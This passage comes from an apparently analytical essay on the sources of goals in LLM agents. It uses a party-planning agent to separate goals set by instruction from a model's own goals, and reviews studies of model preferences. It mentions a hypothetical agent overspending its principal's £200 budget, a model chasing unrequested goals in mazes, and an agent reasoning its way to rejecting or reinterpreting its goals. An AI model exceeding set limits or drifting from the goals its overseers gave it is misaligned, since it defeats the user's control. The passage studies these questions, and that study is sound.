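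While Maria's instruction stands, it makes little difference to our predictions whether the party is her goal or the agent's own, since we can expect the agent to look for another café either way. The predictions differ when Maria cancels the party or changes the instruction, or when following it would conflict with something the model learned in training. A goal derived from her instruction should then disappear or give way, while a goal of the system's own should appear in unrelated tasks that nobody designed to produce it.

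Some tendencies that nobody asked for do appear across situations. GPT-OSS-20B went after useless keys in several kinds of maze, although the prompt told it to reach the goal, but that may be a habit rather than a goal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a separate work with the same title as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, reports that models robustly behave as though some things are good for them and others bad, and that this pattern is becoming more coherent. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found less consistency. Stated preferences matched behaviour only for certain models, and more clearly in some conditions than in others. In another experiment, the answers generally changed when the researchers varied the set-up. If such preferences are stable in newer models, they are better candidates for a model's own goals than any task in a prompt.

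*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* goes further and treats the link between success on long tasks and something like desire as almost a tautology. The three set-ups for organising a party suggest a limit to this claim. Something has to keep choosing steps with the party in mind, but it can be Maria or the developer who wrote the program. Success on a long task is evidence that the whole arrangement, including the people in it, is directed at the goal, but it isn't evidence about any one part until we know which part chose the steps.

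Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for an agent that works out its own steps from a short instruction and changes them when circumstances change. Even then, the goal belongs to the model and its stored text together, and somebody else gave it to them.

### Several sources at once

So far the party has been the agent's only goal, but an agent's behaviour usually has more than one source. *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* traces goals to the human writing that a model learns from, to later training on tasks and feedback, and to the instructions that developers give it. A chain of thought can add goals by combining these. An agent that keeps learning while in use may also come to understand an old goal differently. For example, if it learned to count AI agents as people, an instruction to help people would cover more than the developer meant. However, the post's author acknowledges in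 a reply to a comment that no goal comes from the chain of thought alone, because the reasoning depends on what the model learned in training.

The sources can also conflict. Maria's prompt may ask for a memorable party, the scaffold's standing instructions may set a limit of £200, and the model's training may have rewarded finishing tasks. *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* says that models have mostly done what their prompts told them to, and expresses hope that better reasoning could help an agent notice and reject goals it shouldn't adopt. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* expresses less confidence, because nobody understands goals in models or scaffolded agents well, and memory could give an agent's conclusions about its own goals a lasting effect. *What goals will AIs have?* describes competing hypotheses about what goals future systems would have after large amounts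 of reinforcement learning.

Some experiments have separated the sources of an agent's goal by replacing one and holding the others fixed. Menon and colleagues gave several models the same goal and the same misleading history, and only some returned to the goal, so the difference came from the model. When Arike and colleagues cleared an agent's context and changed nothing else, the length of its earlier profit phase stopped mattering, so the agent's own history was one of the sources.

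Sometimes, though, there is no single source. Suppose Maria's agent overspends in 5% of runs with an ordinary prompt and an ordinary model. Asking for a memorable party raises this to 10%, and so does switching to a model that strongly tends to keep working until a task is finished. Making both changes raises it to 60%. Each change by itself adds only 5 percentage points, and the other 45 points of the rise appear only when the two are combined. A Shapley value would assign half of the rise, 27.5 points, to each change, but that is a rule for dividing credit. It wouldn't show that half of the tendency to overspend was in the prompt and half in the model. Maria could prevent most of the overspending by changing either one, but the prompt is the only one she can rewrite herself.
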